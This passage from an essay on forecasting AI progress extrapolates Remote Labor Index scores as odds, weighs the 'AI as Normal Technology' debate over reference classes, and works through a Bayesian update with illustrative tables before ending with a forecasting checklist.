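The odds are the share of projects that succeed divided by the share that fail. They rose from about 0.026 to 0.188 in eight months, or 28% a month. Another five months at that rate would take them to 0.65, a score of 39%. This method suits scores that cannot pass 100%, because the curve flattens as it approaches that limit. Constant percentage growth in the score itself would take it past 100% in early 2027.

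The close match may be partly luck, since two points are enough to draw a curve but not to test one. If the odds kept growing at the same rate, the best score would reach about 93% by November 2027. The remaining projects may be harder, though, and some of the rise came from the stronger agent software that the Center for AI Safety used to run Fable 5 and the other newer models.

The best score also describes only the best model. In Anthropic's table, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%. Someone whose employer uses either model should start from 21%, although the 41.3% is a better guide to what other models may soon do.

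### Choosing past cases for comparison

A base rate is how often something happens in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. The training in the geopolitical tournament taught people to start from base rates, but it also taught several other techniques, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from using base rates.

It is hard to decide which past cases are similar to AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to gain much from electric power, because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. On this view, AI will also take decades to transform the economy.

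AI's own record suggests faster progress. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, though revenue depends on how much customers buy as well as on what the models can do.

The two comparisons are partly about different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns how quickly AI spreads and changes society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had come to favor their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. By the same logic, an impressive model does not refute their argument. The score of 41.3% is strong evidence about what AI can do, but much weaker evidence about when companies will stop hiring freelancers.

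Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this distinction explicit in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such bottlenecks as fixed, and want research into whether drug testing could become faster.

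They also see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, whose success is easy to check, and open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, but it can't as easily judge whether a research question was worth asking. Their first tests of open-ended AI research had AI agents write papers, which expert reviewers rejected. Epoch AI's finding that no model met its staff standard also suggests a gap.

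The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. To show growth, researchers would have to run the same open-ended test at two dates, and Kapoor and colleagues have reported only the first round, though they plan to repeat it. The Remote Labor Index is also some evidence against a growing gap, because people judge its projects and the score still rose steeply. However, those freelance projects come with a brief, and researchers often have to work out for themselves what the task should be.

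Critics of the slow view think AI will break the historical pattern. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human abilities, including managing other AIs. If a task is still beyond AI, companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

This argument is strongest when applied to the causes of past delays. Electricity spread slowly largely because people had to build equipment, redesign their work and learn new skills. AI reaches customers through computers they already own. If it can also redesign the work and teach the staff, much of what slowed earlier technologies will not slow AI. Some effects don't depend on outside customers. For example, AI used inside Anthropic probably caused most of the speed-up that METR found there. Narayanan (2026) accepts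 in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the comparison with normal technology could fail if there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

But even a very capable AI cannot quickly finish a trial that has to follow patients for five years, and a court can reject its work. Theahura also gives no date. Even if AI eventually does everything people can do, it might take twenty years to get there.

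*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but the reason for the essay's popularity is not evidence of how fast AI will spread.

For now it makes sense to expect fast effects where a business can adopt AI without anyone's permission and check its work easily, as in much of programming, and slower effects are more likely where the law or physical testing limits the pace. For the many questions that fall in between, a forecaster can combine estimates based on past technologies with estimates based on AI's own record. Suppose past technologies suggest a 10% chance that most small law firms will let AI draft routine contracts unsupervised by 2030, and AI's record suggests 50%. Equal weights give 30%. Giving three-quarters of the weight to past technologies gives 20%, and giving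 it to AI's record gives 40%. Choosing the weights takes judgement, but writing them down lets two people see where they disagree.

### Working through the claim

Suppose that in October 2025 a reader thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Fast progress means that AI will be able to do most remote jobs to a professional standard by the end of 2030, and slow progress means that it will not. For each case, the reader writes down how likely different scores on the Remote Labor Index would be in November 2026.

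| Best score in November 2026 | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | New estimate for fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 11% |
| 10% to 40% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 44% |
| Above 40% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 80% |

These chances are only illustrative. The score of 41.3% falls in the bottom row, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. The starting odds were 1 to 1, so the updated odds are 4 to 1 by Bayes' rule, a probability of 80%.

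The reader can also use the table to check their own honesty. Before the result, the three rows had chances of 22.5%, 40% and 37.5%. The new estimates, weighted by those chances, average 50%, which is where the reader started. If every possible score raised the estimate, at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

Next, the reader considers the research papers that expert reviewers rejected. Suppose the reader thinks that, given the index score, these rejections had a 45% chance if progress is fast and a 90% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the odds of fast progress fall from 4 to 2, and the estimate falls to 67%. Both chances have to take the index score into account, or the reader may count the same evidence twice. The reader can consider the two results in either order and reach the same estimate.

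The answer depends heavily on the assumed chances. The table below keeps the 0.6 and the likelihood ratio of 1/2 for the papers fixed and varies the other numbers.

| Starting estimate for fast progress | Chance of a score above 40% if progress is slow | After the score | After the papers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 92% | 86% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 67% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 55% | 38% |
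| 20% | 0.15 | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.15 | 94% | 89% |

The first four rows differ only in how likely the score would be if progress were slow, yet the final estimate ranges from 38% to 86%. An enthusiast can easily neglect this probability, because estimating it means imagining that they are wrong. Considering the opposite helps, because it brings up reasons for a different number. Companies might improve AI's performance on short, well-defined projects while it remained poor at the rest of a job, which is a reason to choose 0.30 instead of 0.15. But a lower number is favoured by the range of the projects, which span 23 fields and average 25 hours of work, so a high score is hard to get from one narrow skill.

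Once people know the score, they can choose whichever number suits them. A sceptic can say that a score of 40% was likely all along, choose 0.50 and end at 55% after the first result. An enthusiast can say that slow progress could hardly have produced that score, choose 0.05 and end at 92%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. If they had written down their numbers in October 2025, they could not have adjusted them to fit the result.

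The evidence that this works is indirect. Celniker and Ditto's study suggests that people judge methods more harshly once they know they dislike the results, and choosing the chances beforehand removes that temptation. Someone can still choose biased chances, but they will have a record to check against later results. Someone who has already seen the headline can describe the test to a friend who hasn't, and ask what scores the friend would expect in each case.

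### A checklist for the next claim

1. Before looking at the result, write down your current estimate. Then write how likely each range of results would be if you are right, and if you are wrong.
2. Find a base rate from at least two reference classes, such as earlier technologies and AI's own record. If they disagree, write down how much weight you give each one.
3. Compare the result with a forecast of no change and with the trend extended in more than one way.
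4. Ask whether you would trust the same test if it had come out the other way. This works better than telling yourself to be fair.
5. Look for specific facts that could show your estimate is wrong. If you find none, do not move towards 50% just to seem modest.
6. Multiply your odds by the likelihood ratio. When another report of the same result appears, count only what it adds.
7. Record the new estimate, the reason for the change and the date on which you will check it.
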